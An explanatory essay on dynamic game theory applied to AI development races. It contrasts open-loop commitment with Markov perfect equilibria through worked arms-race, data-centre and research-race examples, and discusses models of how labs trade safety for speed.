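# Open-loop and Markov perfect equilibria in dynamic models of AI races

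## The AI race as a dynamic game

Game theory is the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. In a dynamic game, players act over time, and their early actions change the situation they face later. Economists have long used dynamic games to study arms races between countries and investment races between firms, and recent papers apply them to AI. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three AI labs that compete for commercial leadership and share the risk of a catastrophe.

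Anyone modeling an AI race as a dynamic game has to decide whether developers commit to a whole investment plan at the start or choose again as the race goes on. Commitment leads to an open-loop equilibrium, while choosing again based on what everyone has built so far leads to a Markov perfect equilibrium. This decision can change how hard the developers race, in either direction, even when costs, prizes and technology stay the same. *Markov interactions in a class of dynamic games* (Figuières, 2004) lists four studies in which players who react compete harder than players who commit, and four in which they compete less hard.

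### Players, payoffs and stocks

In a simple AI race, the players are two developers, A and B. Each repeatedly decides how much to invest in chips, data centres and research. A player's payoff is what it tries to maximize, which for a firm is usually profit, meaning earnings minus the cost of investing. A's earnings rise with its own capability and fall with B's, so each developer's payoff depends on what both of them do. Gan and Fudenberg and Koh count a catastrophe only as the end of the developers' own future profits, and leave out the harm to everyone else.

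Investment is a flow, so much per year. What it builds up is a stock, a quantity that past investment has left behind and that matters for future payoffs. Computing capacity is a stock, and so is capability or knowledge about safety. Figuières uses a standard rule for how a stock changes:

change in stock per year = investment − b × stock

The rate of depreciation, b, is the fraction of the stock that wears out or goes out of date each year. If b is 20 percent, a developer with 100 units of computing capacity has to add 20 a year to maintain that capacity. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no depreciation. Capability is the sum of past development, so a firm that pauses keeps everything it has. This assumption suits research findings better than computing hardware, which ages.

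A firm values money later less than money now. At an annual discount rate r, a payoff t years away is worth e^(−rt) times its face value. Gan sets the rate at 0.25 percent a month. In the baseline of Gan's model, the race takes 18 months, but it would take 69 if the labs followed a common rule. At this discount rate, a prize 18 months away keeps about 96 percent of its value and one 69 months away keeps about 84 percent, so impatience alone is a weak reason to hurry. Fudenberg and Koh also discount for the chance of a disaster, multiplying each future profit by the probability that no disaster has happened by then.

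A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only its own. In Gan's baseline, all three labs put 50 percent of their computing power into capability research, and none would gain by choosing another share while the others kept theirs. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome, even for the players. Racing at 50 percent carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, an assumption Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the labs chose a common share to maximise their joint payoff, they would put 0.06 percent into capability research and the probability would fall to 6 percent. But each lab could then gain by raising its own share.

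The meaning of "while the others keep theirs" depends on the kind of strategy. If B's strategy is a schedule of spending, B spends the same amounts whatever A does. If it is a rule, such as "build more when A has more", B keeps the rule but changes its spending as soon as A builds. Because A expects different responses from B in the two cases, the equilibria can differ.

### One choice or a sequence of choices

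In a game played only once, a player has no later chance to respond to a rival's choice. In a well-known 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, for example, AI developers decide only once how much safety to give up for speed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that questions of observing and coordinating over time do not arise in this model.

A model can unfold over time without raising these questions. In Gan's model, computing capacity doubles every six months, and capability and safety knowledge grow from month to month, but each lab picks one research share at the outset and keeps it to the end. Gan lists strategies that change over time, and leads that rivals can observe, among the factors that could change how fast the labs go.

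When choices accumulate, past investment affects the present through the stock of capacity it leaves. Suppose A starts with nothing and adds 20 units of capacity a year, with 20 percent depreciation. It owns 20 units after the first year, 36 after the second and almost 49 after the third. When B decides what to do in the fourth year, it faces a rival with almost 49 units, whether or not it remembers how A built them. This is why stocks matter so much to the theory. In many models of rivalry, players repeat the same one-off game, and past moves matter only because players remember them and can reward or punish them. *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) notes that some formal models of arms races include no build-up of weapons over several periods.

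Figuières distinguishes two effects of investing today when stocks accumulate and players can choose again. The investor has a larger stock tomorrow, and the rival acts differently tomorrow because its decision depends on the stocks. If players commit to their future investments in advance, only the first effect remains.

### What a developer knows when it acts

A model's information structure settles this by specifying what each player knows when it acts and whether it can still change its plan. *More Information is Not Always Better* (2025) describes two extremes, one in which every player knows only the state of the game at the start and another in which every player knows the full current state at every moment. In *How Cooperation and Competition Arise in Regional Climate Policies* (2022), the players are regions of the world, and the first extreme means that each region plans all its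 decisions at time zero.

Without a rival or random events, a decision-maker can work out in advance what stocks it will have at each date and what it will want to do then, so a plan and a rule lead to the same spending. With a rival, this no longer holds, because A cares about what B *would* do if A built more than B expected.

A developer cannot adjust its spending to its rival's if it is unable to change its own plans or to observe what the rival is doing. It may know exactly what the rival is building but be locked into contracts for chips and power that it signed years ago, or it may be free to change its plans every week but have no idea what the rival is building. A modeller can treat the two cases alike. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw (1987), in *Perfect equilibrium in a model of competitive arms accumulation*, interpret their open-loop solution both ways, as describing countries that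 commit in advance to a path of arms investment and countries that cannot see each other's weapons.

### The data-centre case

Developer A is considering enlarging its data centre. The numbers here are invented, and only the comparison matters. An extension costs 10 and would earn 3 in its first year, with earnings then shrinking by 20 percent a year as the chips age. A discounts at 5 percent a year, so these earnings are worth 3 ÷ (0.20 + 0.05) = 12 today. A second extension would also cost 10, but its earnings are worth only 9 today because A would fill it with less valuable work. Each extension that developer B builds takes customers from A and costs A 3.

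If B has already fixed its spending, A can ignore B when it weighs each extension, because any harm B's data centres do to A is the same whether or not A builds. The first extension gains A 12 − 10 = 2 and the second loses it 1, so A builds only the first.

Now suppose B can watch A's construction and respond to it, with costs and prizes unchanged. Each of A's extensions is worth 3 less to A if B responds by building one of its own, and 3 more if B responds by cancelling one it would otherwise have built.

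| Net gain to A | B keeps to its plan | B builds one more in reply | B cancels one in reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| First extension | +2 | −1 | +5 |
| Second extension | −1 | −4 | +2 |
| Extensions A builds | 1 | 0 | 2 |

So A builds one extension, none or two, and the only thing that differs is what B does after A has built.

Both kinds of reply have precedents in older work. Reynolds (1987), in *Capacity Investment, Preemption and Commitment in an Infinite Horizon Model*, studied two firms that build production capacity. When the firms can react to each other, each invests less the more capacity its rival has, which gives both a reason to expand early and crowd the other out. That reason disappears when they commit to their investments in advance. In van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's model, reacting has the opposite effect. When a country buys one more weapon, its rival becomes less secure and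 buys more weapons too, which cancels part of the security the first country gained. Each country foresees this and buys less, so countries that can observe each other's arsenals end up with smaller ones than countries that commit in advance.

It is not obvious which of these an AI race resembles. If A builds a larger data centre, B might conclude that the market is taken, or it might take fright and try to catch up. The table doesn't settle this because B's reply is assumed in it. A proper model has to derive the reply from B's own costs and payoffs, while B makes the same calculation about A. B may also have no reason to react. In a case described by van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw, each extra weapon adds the same amount to a country's security however large the rival's arsenal is, so neither country has any reason to respond to the other, and it makes no difference whether they can watch each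 other.

The same logic applies to a developer's decision to stop. If B's plan is fixed, B will continue even if A stops, so A loses ground by stopping. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that each prefer to stop once the danger is high enough, provided the other stops too. If a firm knows that its rival will see it stop and then want to stop as well, it has a much better reason to stop first.

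### Racing hard and running risks

Racing intensity is how much a developer invests, or how fast it develops AI. Gan measures it as the share of computing power that goes into capability research. Fudenberg and Koh measure it as a speed between zero and one, where zero means a firm has paused and one means it is racing. Pacing, which means advancing only as fast as safety does, falls between the two.

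The risk of disaster need not rise and fall with the intensity of the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, the risk depends on how far the more advanced firm is above a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research and institutions improve. Two firms can race at full speed without risk as long as both are below the threshold. If a firm passes the threshold and then pauses, the risk continues until the threshold rises to its level.

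A harder race is not always more dangerous. In Gan's model, if safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, the labs respond by racing harder, and the share of computing power they put into capability research rises from 50 to 61 percent. The probability of catastrophe still falls from 75 to 66 percent, though it would have fallen to 63 percent if the labs had not sped up. So showing that developers race harder when they can react does not by itself show that they are more likely to cause a disaster. Risk can also rise when each lab races less hard. When Gan adds labs that each bring their own fixed danger, the share each lab puts into capability research can fall while the total risk goes up.

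## Open-loop equilibrium: committing to a whole investment path

An open-loop strategy is an investment path that a player fixes at the start as a function of time alone. For a developer, it might be 10 units of computing capacity in the first year, 12 in the second and 15 in the third. An open-loop equilibrium is a set of such paths, one for each player, in which each path is the best reply to the others. The players choose at the same moment, so no player can use its commitment to influence another's.

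Stocks still change from year to year, and investment can too, but the players make all their decisions at the outset. *Preempting Preemptive Investment* (Novy-Marx, 2009) therefore calls these equilibria "really static". A plan can still depend on events that no player controls. In one model the paper discusses, demand moves at random, and each of two firms commits to expanding whenever demand reaches a new high relative to supply. Neither firm responds to its rival, so each keeps to its plan even if the other builds far too much.

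### How to solve for the paths

The usual method is the maximum principle, a result from control theory. It replaces the choice of a whole path with conditions that must hold at every moment along it.

Start with player A and take B's path as given. Let λ be the marginal value of A's own stock, meaning what one more unit would add to A's discounted future payoff. A should keep investing until the last unit costs as much as it is worth:

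marginal cost of investment = λ

The next condition governs how λ changes over time. An extra unit of stock benefits A this year and may be worth more or less next year. Holding it also costs A something, because A has to wait for the later benefits and because part of the unit wears out. With a discount rate r and a rate of depreciation δ, the two sides balance when

(r + δ) × λ = this year's benefit from one more unit + change in λ per year

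By the same reasoning, a fair rent for a machine has to cover interest and wear, less any rise in the machine's price.

B's path affects A's plan only through this year's benefit from an extra unit, which may be worth more to A when B has a lot. A knows B's stock at any date from B's schedule. A could also work out how much it would be hurt if B had one more unit, but A's plan doesn't depend on that number, because nothing A does will change what B builds.

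Finally, the discounted value of A's stock must shrink to zero in the distant future, which rules out building capacity that never brings a return. B faces the same conditions with the roles reversed. An open-loop equilibrium is a pair of paths that satisfies both sets of conditions.

### The arms model

Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw wrote their model of arms accumulation in 1986, with the Cold War in mind. Each government pays for weapons out of taxes, which leaves its citizens less to consume. A country's security depends only on its lead, x, which is its own stock of weapons minus its rival's. If both countries add the same number of weapons, neither is any safer. Leaving out a constant, a country that invests g in weapons gets this payoff per year:

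−½θ₂g² + θ₃x − ½θ₄x²

The first term is the burden of weapons spending, which quadruples when spending doubles. In the other two terms, θ₃ sets the value of a small lead, and θ₄ sets how fast further gains lose value. The best lead is θ₃/θ₄. The original formula also includes a cost proportional to spending, but van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw note that setting it to zero avoids solutions with negative weapons stocks. Each stock grows by g and shrinks by δ times its size.

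The maximum principle now gives two equations for each country. The marginal cost of investment is θ₂g, and one more weapon adds θ₃ − θ₄x to this year's payoff:

θ₂g = λ

(r + δ)λ = θ₃ − θ₄x + change in λ per year

The two countries are alike, so if they start level they stay level and x is always zero. The marginal value of a weapon is then constant at θ₃/(r + δ), and each country invests

g = θ₃ / [θ₂(r + δ)]

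With the purely illustrative values r = δ = 0.1, θ₂ = 1, θ₃ = 0.2 and θ₄ = 0.06, each country invests 0.2 ÷ 0.2 = 1 unit a year. A tenth of the stock depreciates each year, so the stock levels off at 10, where depreciation equals investment. Two countries that start with no weapons each have about 6.3 units after ten years and then approach 10. Each would like a lead of 3.3 units, but their stocks remain equal, and each bears a burden of ½ every year from investing.

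If the countries chose their investment together, with equal weight on each, they would buy nothing and let their existing weapons wear out. One more weapon for A adds as much to A's security as it takes from B's, so the pair gains nothing and still has to pay. But this agreement wouldn't hold by itself, because if B committed to buying nothing, a first weapon would be worth 0.2 ÷ 0.2 = 1 to A and would cost almost nothing.

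More patient countries arm more heavily, because a weapon costs money now and gives security for years. If the discount rate falls from 0.1 to 0.05, investment rises from 1 to 1.33 and the stock from 10 to 13.3.

The cooperative result of zero is a poor guide to AI because it depends on the assumption that only the lead matters. A developer earns money from a capable AI system even if its rival has an equally good one, so two developers acting together would normally still build something. The model also has no catastrophe and no finishing line. It is useful because it is simple enough to solve exactly, both for countries that commit and for countries that react.

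### What happens when a plan meets a surprise

A plan is time-consistent if a player who reconsiders it later, after everything has gone as expected, would choose to continue with it. Open-loop equilibria have this property. If both countries in the example reconsider their plans when each has 10 weapons, they again choose to invest 1 a year.

Subgame perfection is stricter than time consistency because it requires strategies to remain best replies after every history, including histories the equilibrium never reaches. Novy-Marx uses "dynamic consistency" as another name for subgame perfection, but separating the two concepts is useful because an open-loop equilibrium can be time-consistent without being subgame perfect.

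Suppose that A has 10 weapons and discovers that B has 12, not the 10 that A expected. Under its old plan, A would still invest 1. If both countries keep to their plans, B's advantage shrinks only as its extra weapons wear out. Another weapon now adds 0.2 + 0.06 × 2 = 0.32 to A's payoff this year, rather than the 0.2 that A expected. Counting later years too, as the gap slowly closes, that weapon is worth 1.4 to A. Its marginal cost is only 1, so A would do better to invest more.

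How much more A should invest depends on what B does. If A alone makes a new plan and B keeps investing 1, A should start at about 1.27. If both switch to the new open-loop equilibrium from stocks of 10 and 12, A starts at about 1.23, while B, which is ahead, cuts back to 0.77.

| Illustrative case | A invests at first | B invests at first | B's lead after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their old plans | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
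| Only A makes a new plan | 1.27 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Both make new plans | 1.23 | 0.77 | 0.4 |

When both countries replan, A's investment is 1 + 0.114 × (B's stock − A's stock). Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw warn against reading this formula as a rule for reacting to a rival, since countries that have committed can't adjust to each other's stocks. Replanning every year wouldn't make it a good rule either. Each year A would treat B's schedule as fixed, although any extra weapon A built would lead B to invest more when it next planned. A country that foresees this response invests a different amount even when the stocks are level.

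Novy-Marx also raises a practical objection. When a rival over-invests, the open-loop plan may require a firm to keep building capacity it knows will lose money, and the firm has no obvious way to commit to that.

### A research race with a schedule

Neither side ever wins in the arms model, but a discovery can end a research race. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the early economic models of research races gave each firm a single investment choice, and Reinganum then let firms commit to research efforts that vary over time. *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum, 1982) did this for any number of firms by combining game theory with control theory.

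An invented example shows why the timing matters. Two labs compete for a discovery worth 1 to whichever makes it first and nothing to the other. A lab that works at intensity u makes the discovery at a rate of u per year and pays ½u² per year. The contest ends on a fixed date, and the labs don't discount the future.

If a lab makes the discovery today, it gains the prize, worth 1, but gives up its chance of winning later, worth W. One more unit of effort is therefore worth 1 − W and costs u, where u is the lab's intensity, so the lab sets u = 1 − W. Five years before the deadline, W is about 0.33 and each lab works at an intensity of 0.67. With one year left, W has fallen to 0.24 and intensity has risen to 0.76. At the deadline there is no later chance to lose, so intensity reaches 1. Both labs can set this schedule on the first day and follow it for as long as nobody has won. A model that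 allowed only one level of effort would not show this increase.

The example borrows Reinganum's assumption that a firm's chance of success today depends on today's research and not on what it did before. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out that such a contest is hardly a race, since no firm can pull ahead. A firm would learn nothing useful from a rival's past spending, so firms that commit and firms that react can end up doing the same research. AI developers build on their earlier work, so this result may not carry over.

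### AI race models with only one decision

Several models of AI races have no investment schedule. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds. A team can therefore improve its chance of winning by choosing a lower s.

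The probability of disaster depends heavily on what the teams know. Suppose two teams have capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, and each thinks its rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 50 percent probability of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, and 67 percent if both teams know both capabilities. In the second case, the leading team can see how close its rival is, and it takes large risks when the gap is small.

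In this model, the teams respond to what they learn about capabilities before they choose, but they can't respond to each other's safety decisions, because each team makes only one and they all choose at the same time. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium by cutting safety a little at a time, each in response to the other, but they leave those steps out of the model. In a footnote, they mention a dynamic process as a possible refinement.

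*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms leads them to devote a larger share to speed and makes a catastrophe more likely once one of them succeeds. Fudenberg and Koh describe this model as the static game of Armstrong and colleagues with market structure added.

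As in an open-loop equilibrium, a team in these models that considers cutting safety assumes its rivals' choices will stay the same. But the models are not open-loop differential games, in which players commit to paths and stocks change continuously. They have no stock that investment builds up and depreciation reduces, and no marginal value that changes as the race goes on. They also have no midpoint at which a team could find its rival unexpectedly far ahead and respond. To find out whether commitment drives their results, a modeller would first have to add stocks and later decisions. Gan's model already has the stocks but not the later decisions.

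In these models, commitment can also mean making a choice that competitors see before they make their own. UChicago Harris (2026), summarising the paper by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, reports that if one company convincingly commits to slower and safer development, its competitors should slow down too. That works only if the company commits first. In an open-loop equilibrium all companies commit at once, so one company's promise of restraint cannot influence the others' choices.

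Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add an earlier stage to the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Before choosing how safe to be, firms can promise to donate part of any enormous profits, which makes winning less valuable and leads them to take more care. Bova and colleagues then check whether firms would want to withdraw from this promise once they learn everyone's capabilities, and find that they rarely would. An open-loop equilibrium does not by itself guarantee that firms would want to keep a promise after learning new information. Each firm still chooses its level of safety only once.

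### Why modellers still use it

One reason is that open-loop equilibria are much easier to calculate. A player needs to know the value of its stock only along the path it expects to follow. When players can react, each needs a value for every combination of stocks, including combinations that never occur. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw note that the resulting equations usually have no exact solution. They can solve their own equations because payoffs are quadratic and stocks change linearly. For the open-loop version, a single equation gives the long-run stock of weapons for much more general costs and benefits.

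The arms model also has just one open-loop solution of this kind. If players can react to everything they remember, they can threaten each other, which makes many equilibria possible. Even when firms respond only to current conditions, Novy-Marx finds several equilibria, ranging from fierce competition to sharing monopoly profits. A modeller who wants a single prediction may prefer to assume commitment, but the convenience of that assumption is not evidence that real developers commit.

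The better argument for open-loop equilibrium is that some plans are binding, like a signed contract for chips, and others are hidden from rivals. If B's two extra weapons are secret, A has no reason to change its plan, and investing 1 is still its best choice given what it knows. This argument fails if A finds out about the weapons while it can still change its orders.

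## Markov perfect equilibrium: reacting to current stocks

If A discovers B's extra weapons while it can still change its orders, it needs a plan for any number of weapons B might have, whether 11, 12 or 30. A Markov strategy, also called a feedback strategy, is a rule that sets investment based on the current stocks, regardless of how they arose. One example is "invest 0.7, plus 0.1 for every weapon the rival is ahead."

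A Markov perfect equilibrium is a set of Markov strategies that are best replies to one another from every possible combination of stocks. This makes it subgame perfect, which an open-loop equilibrium need not be.

If a rival's investment depends only on current stocks, a firm gains nothing by remembering anything else. Fudenberg and Koh prove that in their AI race, when one firm uses a Markov strategy, at least one of the other firm's best replies is also a Markov strategy, even if that other firm can use everything it remembers. It is therefore enough to compare a Markov strategy with other Markov strategies when checking whether it is a best reply.

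### Which parts of the past still matter

The stocks are easy to list in the arms model, but in other games it is less obvious what a rule should depend on. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium I. Observable Actions*, complain that economists had mostly decided this case by case, and derive the answer from the game itself.

Their test compares two histories, or complete records of what everyone has done so far. Suppose the other players behave the same way after both. If a player would then rank its possible future plans in the same order after either one, the difference between the histories is irrelevant to payoffs, and a Markov strategy cannot depend on it. The payoff-relevant state is the information that remains after grouping together as many histories as this test allows.

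In the arms model, a Markov strategy can depend only on the gap between the two stocks, because security depends only on that gap and weapons wear out at the same rate on both sides. Two countries with 10 and 12 weapons therefore face the same decision as two countries with 50 and 52. Fudenberg and Koh's model starts with three quantities, the two firms' capabilities and the safety threshold. If all three rise by the same amount, every future profit grows by the same proportion, so the ranking of plans does not change. Only the leader's distance above the safety threshold and its lead over the follower matter, and the strategies that Fudenberg and Koh construct depend only on these two numbers.

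Maskin and Tirole give several reasons for studying Markov strategies. Ruling out other strategies usually leaves fewer equilibria, and the models are easier to simulate and to estimate from data. They also argue that "bygones are bygones", so players should behave the same way in two situations that offer the same choices and payoffs. And Markov strategies are simple, because no player pays attention to something merely because the others do.

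The economist Ariel Rubinstein objected to this claim of simplicity with a bargaining example. Suppose a player's strategy is always to demand half of a sum of money, but the player has demanded 60 percent in each of the last 17 rounds. If strategies ignore the past, the other player must still expect a demand for half in round 18. Maskin and Tirole partly sympathize but reply that the example is about a player whose preferences the other doesn't know. They argue that a model of that situation should include the other player's beliefs about those preferences, and past demands then matter because they change those beliefs.

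This is a good defence of the concept, but it makes the modeller's job harder. If rivals are unsure how much a developer cares about safety, they can learn something about its future behavior from its broken promises, and a model whose only stocks are chips and capability leaves that out.

### Solving the arms model again

The usual way to find a Markov perfect equilibrium is dynamic programming, which starts from a value function, V. For any gap, V gives a country's discounted future payoff if both countries follow their rules from then on.

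Let x be A's lead, as before. The value function has to satisfy

r × V(x) = this year's payoff + change in V per year

This treats V like the price of an asset. Interest on the price has to equal the asset's income plus its gain in value.

A's lead grows with A's investment and shrinks with B's investment and with wear. If V′(x) is the value of one more unit of lead, then

change in V per year = V′(x) × (A's investment − B's investment − δx)

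One more weapon gives A one more unit of lead, so V′(x) is also the marginal value of A's own stock. As in the open-loop solution, this has to equal the marginal cost of investment:

θ₂ × A's investment = V′(x)

But V′(x) now depends on what B would do at every gap, while B's rule depends in turn on A's. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw get round this circularity by guessing that the value function is quadratic. Their guess allows for each country's stock separately, but in the solution only the gap matters, so it is enough to write

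V(x) = p₀ + p₁x − ½Px²

The number p₁ is the value of a first unit of lead. P is the curvature, the amount by which each unit of lead reduces the value of the next. It follows that V′(x) = p₁ − Px, so A invests (p₁ − Px)/θ₂. B is in the same position with a lead of −x, and it invests (p₁ + Px)/θ₂. Substituting these rules into the equation for V gives

r(p₀ + p₁x − ½Px²) = −(p₁ − Px)²/(2θ₂) + θ₃x − ½θ₄x² − (p₁ − Px)(2P/θ₂ + δ)x

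The two sides have to be equal at every gap. This is possible only if the x² terms on the left match those on the right, and likewise the x terms. Matching the x² terms gives the curvature:

3P²/θ₂ + (r + 2δ)P − θ₄ = 0

Matching the x terms gives p₁, and dividing that by θ₂ gives each country's investment when the stocks are level:

g = θ₃ / [θ₂(r + δ) + P]

With the same illustrative numbers (r = δ = 0.1, θ₂ = 1, θ₃ = 0.2 and θ₄ = 0.06), the first equation becomes 3P² + 0.3P − 0.06 = 0, so P = 0.1. Each country then invests 0.2 ÷ 0.3 = 0.667 a year when the stocks are equal, and its stock settles at 6.67. Both figures are one third below the open-loop results, because each country expects its rival to respond to an extra weapon by buying more.

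| Illustrative result | Open-loop | Markov perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Investment at level stocks | 1 | 0.667 |
| Long-run stock of each country | 10 | 6.67 |
| Yearly burden of investing | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Investment if the rival unexpectedly leads by 2 | 1 under the old plan | 0.867 |

Neither country has a lead in the long run of either equilibrium, so the smaller arsenals save money without making anyone less secure.

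A's full rule is to invest 0.667 + 0.1 × (B's stock − A's stock). The reaction coefficient is 0.1, so A invests 0.1 more for each extra weapon B has. If B leads by 2, A invests 0.867 and B invests 0.467. The gap then closes at a rate of 30 percent a year, with 10 points due to wear and 20 to the difference in investment. After five years, the gap is about 0.45.

A side that is behind can invest more in response and still see its arsenal shrink. If A has 10 weapons and B has 12, A loses 1 weapon a year to wear and builds only 0.867, although that is more than it would build if the two stocks were equal.

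The equation for P also has a negative solution, −0.2, under which a country would invest more the further ahead it was, and any gap would grow by 30 percent a year. The losses from the growing gap would outgrow the discounting, so this cannot be a best reply. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw reject the extra solutions of their own equations because the value functions would have the wrong curvature. Under the solution they keep, a country with a lead of more than 6.67 would invest a negative amount, so the investment rule is exact at every gap only if countries can dismantle weapons at the same cost as building them.

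### Threats that depend on memory

Suppose two countries each have 5 weapons and agree to buy no more. Each plans to buy nothing unless someone buys, and then to follow the Markov rule above permanently. If each sees the other's purchases almost immediately, neither wants to buy. A country that bought would gain a tiny lead and then enter an arms race that, with these numbers, costs it about 2.2 in discounted terms.

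This is not a Markov strategy, because investment depends on past conduct as well as current stocks. Suppose each country has 4 weapons. If their stocks have simply worn down to that level, each country buys nothing. If they have 4 each after a burst of buying, each invests 0.667.

Subgame perfection rules out only threats that a country would not want to carry out. This threat is credible, because once the arms race has started, investing according to the Markov rule is each country's best reply to the other. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw therefore go too far when they write that subgame perfection rules out equilibria based on such threats. The further requirement that strategies depend only on current stocks excludes the agreement. Fudenberg and Koh treat the two requirements separately, looking first for Markov perfect equilibria in their AI race and then for subgame perfect equilibria in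 which firms can base their actions on the whole history of the race.

### An open-loop plan written as a rule

If A always followed the open-loop replanning formula, 1 + 0.114 × (B's stock − A's stock), it would be using a Markov strategy. But the formula is not part of a Markov perfect equilibrium, because it is not A's best reply when B follows the same rule.

If B actually follows the formula and A knows it, A's best reply when their stocks are equal is to invest about 0.72 rather than 1. B's best reply to A's new rule is then to invest about 0.69. A's next reply is about 0.67, and the replies converge to the Markov perfect rule.

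A country's investment responds to a gap almost equally strongly in the two formulas, with coefficients of 0.114 and 0.1. The formulas differ mainly in how much the country invests when there is no gap, so evidence that a country spends more when it is behind would not show which equilibrium it was in. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw cite the name "open-loop, open-eye" solution for the first formula, meaning that the country can see the stocks but still treats its rival's spending as fixed.

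The term "closed-loop" can cause similar confusion. Some economists use it for any strategy that responds to stocks. Feichtinger, Hartl and colleagues (2022), in *Asymmetric Information in a Capital Accumulation Differential Game*, study "closed-loop memoryless" strategies, in which investment can depend on the date, the current stocks and the starting stocks. They point out that these strategies are not Markov perfect because they depend on the starting stocks. Two races that reach the same stocks on the same date could continue differently if they started with different stocks.

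### Why there can be many equilibria

Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw expected that requiring subgame perfection would typically leave only one equilibrium. Later research suggests this was optimistic. Even guessing a quadratic value function may not give a unique equilibrium. Feichtinger and colleagues mention two earlier studies of the same investment game that found different Markov equilibria because they started from slightly different quadratic value functions.

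More seriously, matching coefficients can find only the kind of rule the modeller guessed. A quadratic value function always gives a linear rule, in which investment changes by the same amount for each extra unit of stock. Other rules may also be best replies to each other.

This is easiest to see in a game with one shared stock, such as carbon in the atmosphere. Each country benefits from its own emissions and suffers from the total stock. If all countries use the same rule, the equilibrium conditions reduce to a differential equation. For any stock and any level of emissions at that stock, the equation gives the slope the rule must have. A modeller can pick a starting point on a graph and follow the slopes to draw a curve, and a different starting point usually gives a different curve. Each curve is a candidate equilibrium rule, and the linear rule is only one of them.

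In *Nonlinear strategies in dynamic duopolistic competition with sticky prices*, Mino and Tsutsui (1990) studied such rules for two competing firms whose market price adjusts slowly. According to *On a Nonlinear Feedback Strategy Equilibrium of a Dynamic Game*, they proved that some of the equilibria come close to collusion, even though neither firm's rule depends on the other's past conduct. Dockner and Long (1993) then found nonlinear equilibria in a climate game of the kind just described.

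If this is right, knowing that players react to current stocks is not enough to predict how hard they compete. Depending on the rules they use, they may compete fiercely or do almost as well as if they had a binding agreement.

But many of these curves cannot be extended to every stock. At some point the curve becomes vertical, and beyond it the rule doesn't specify what to do. A player could deviate and push the stock into that range, where its payoff can't be calculated, so nobody can show that the deviation is unprofitable. Critics have therefore questioned whether these "local" equilibria are equilibria at all, since Markov perfection requires best replies from every stock.

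Jaakkola and Wagener (2026), in *Markov-Perfect Equilibria in Differential Games*, answer this objection by joining pieces of different curves into rules that cover every stock but jump where one piece ends and the next begins. They find all the equilibria of the climate game in which every country uses the same rule, with a finite number of jumps. The linear rule, cut off at zero emissions, is the only continuous one. From any starting stock, every other equilibrium whose value function has no jumps gives the players at least as high a payoff as the linear rule does.

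In a stylised example with five equal countries, the best equilibrium closes between 50 and 100 percent of the welfare gap between the linear equilibrium and full cooperation. In these good equilibria, the countries hold the carbon stock at a low level. If it rises slightly above that level, their strategies require all of them to emit more, and the stock drifts up to a much more harmful level. Each country foresees this and so avoids emitting extra. The threat resembles the one in the arms agreement, but the size of the stock triggers it, regardless of who caused the increase.

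Some equilibria are worse than the linear one when the carbon stock is already high. In these equilibria, each country emits heavily because the others do and because no country could stop the rise alone. Jaakkola and Wagener conclude that climate negotiations are largely about choosing a good equilibrium, which countries would then have no reason to leave.

Their theorems don't establish how many equilibria the arms model has, because they cover a single stock that is bad for everyone, whereas a lead in weapons is good for one country and bad for the other. Opposed interests may allow even more equilibria. For two players and a single stock, *Infinite Horizon Noncooperative Differential Games* finds only one solution that meets its mathematical conditions when both players want the stock to move in the same direction. When a change in the stock benefits one player exactly as much as it hurts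 the other, it finds examples with infinitely many. The figure of 0.667 is therefore best read as the result for linear rules. A linear rule is a natural place to start because it is simple and covers every gap, but anyone who compares 0.667 with the open-loop result of 1 has already chosen among possible Markov equilibria.

The problem also arises in discrete-time models. In *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II*, Maskin and Tirole study two firms that take turns setting prices, each reacting only to the other's current price. In some equilibria the price stays steady, because a firm that cut it would set off a price war. In others the firms repeatedly undercut each other until one raises its price and the cycle starts again.

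### Rules that jump

The good climate equilibria depend on discontinuous rules, and many plausible strategies for an AI developer are also discontinuous, such as "go at full speed until you reach the safety threshold, then slow down." In continuous time, such a rule can fail to determine what happens.

In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, two firms race at speed 1 except when their capability exactly equals the safety threshold, where they slow to the threshold's speed. Suppose their capability starts at 0, while the threshold starts at 1 and rises by ½ a year. The firms reach the threshold after two years, when their capability and the threshold are both 2.

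They might then stay on the threshold. Their capability equals the threshold at every moment, so their speed under the rule is ½, and two years later they are at 3 and still safe. But they might also continue at full speed. They are then on the threshold for only an instant, and slowing down for an instant doesn't affect how far they get. Immediately afterward they are above the threshold, where the rule is to race. After two years they are at 4, which is 1 above the threshold, and exposed to disaster. Both paths are consistent with the rule, so the rule alone doesn't determine what the firms earn.

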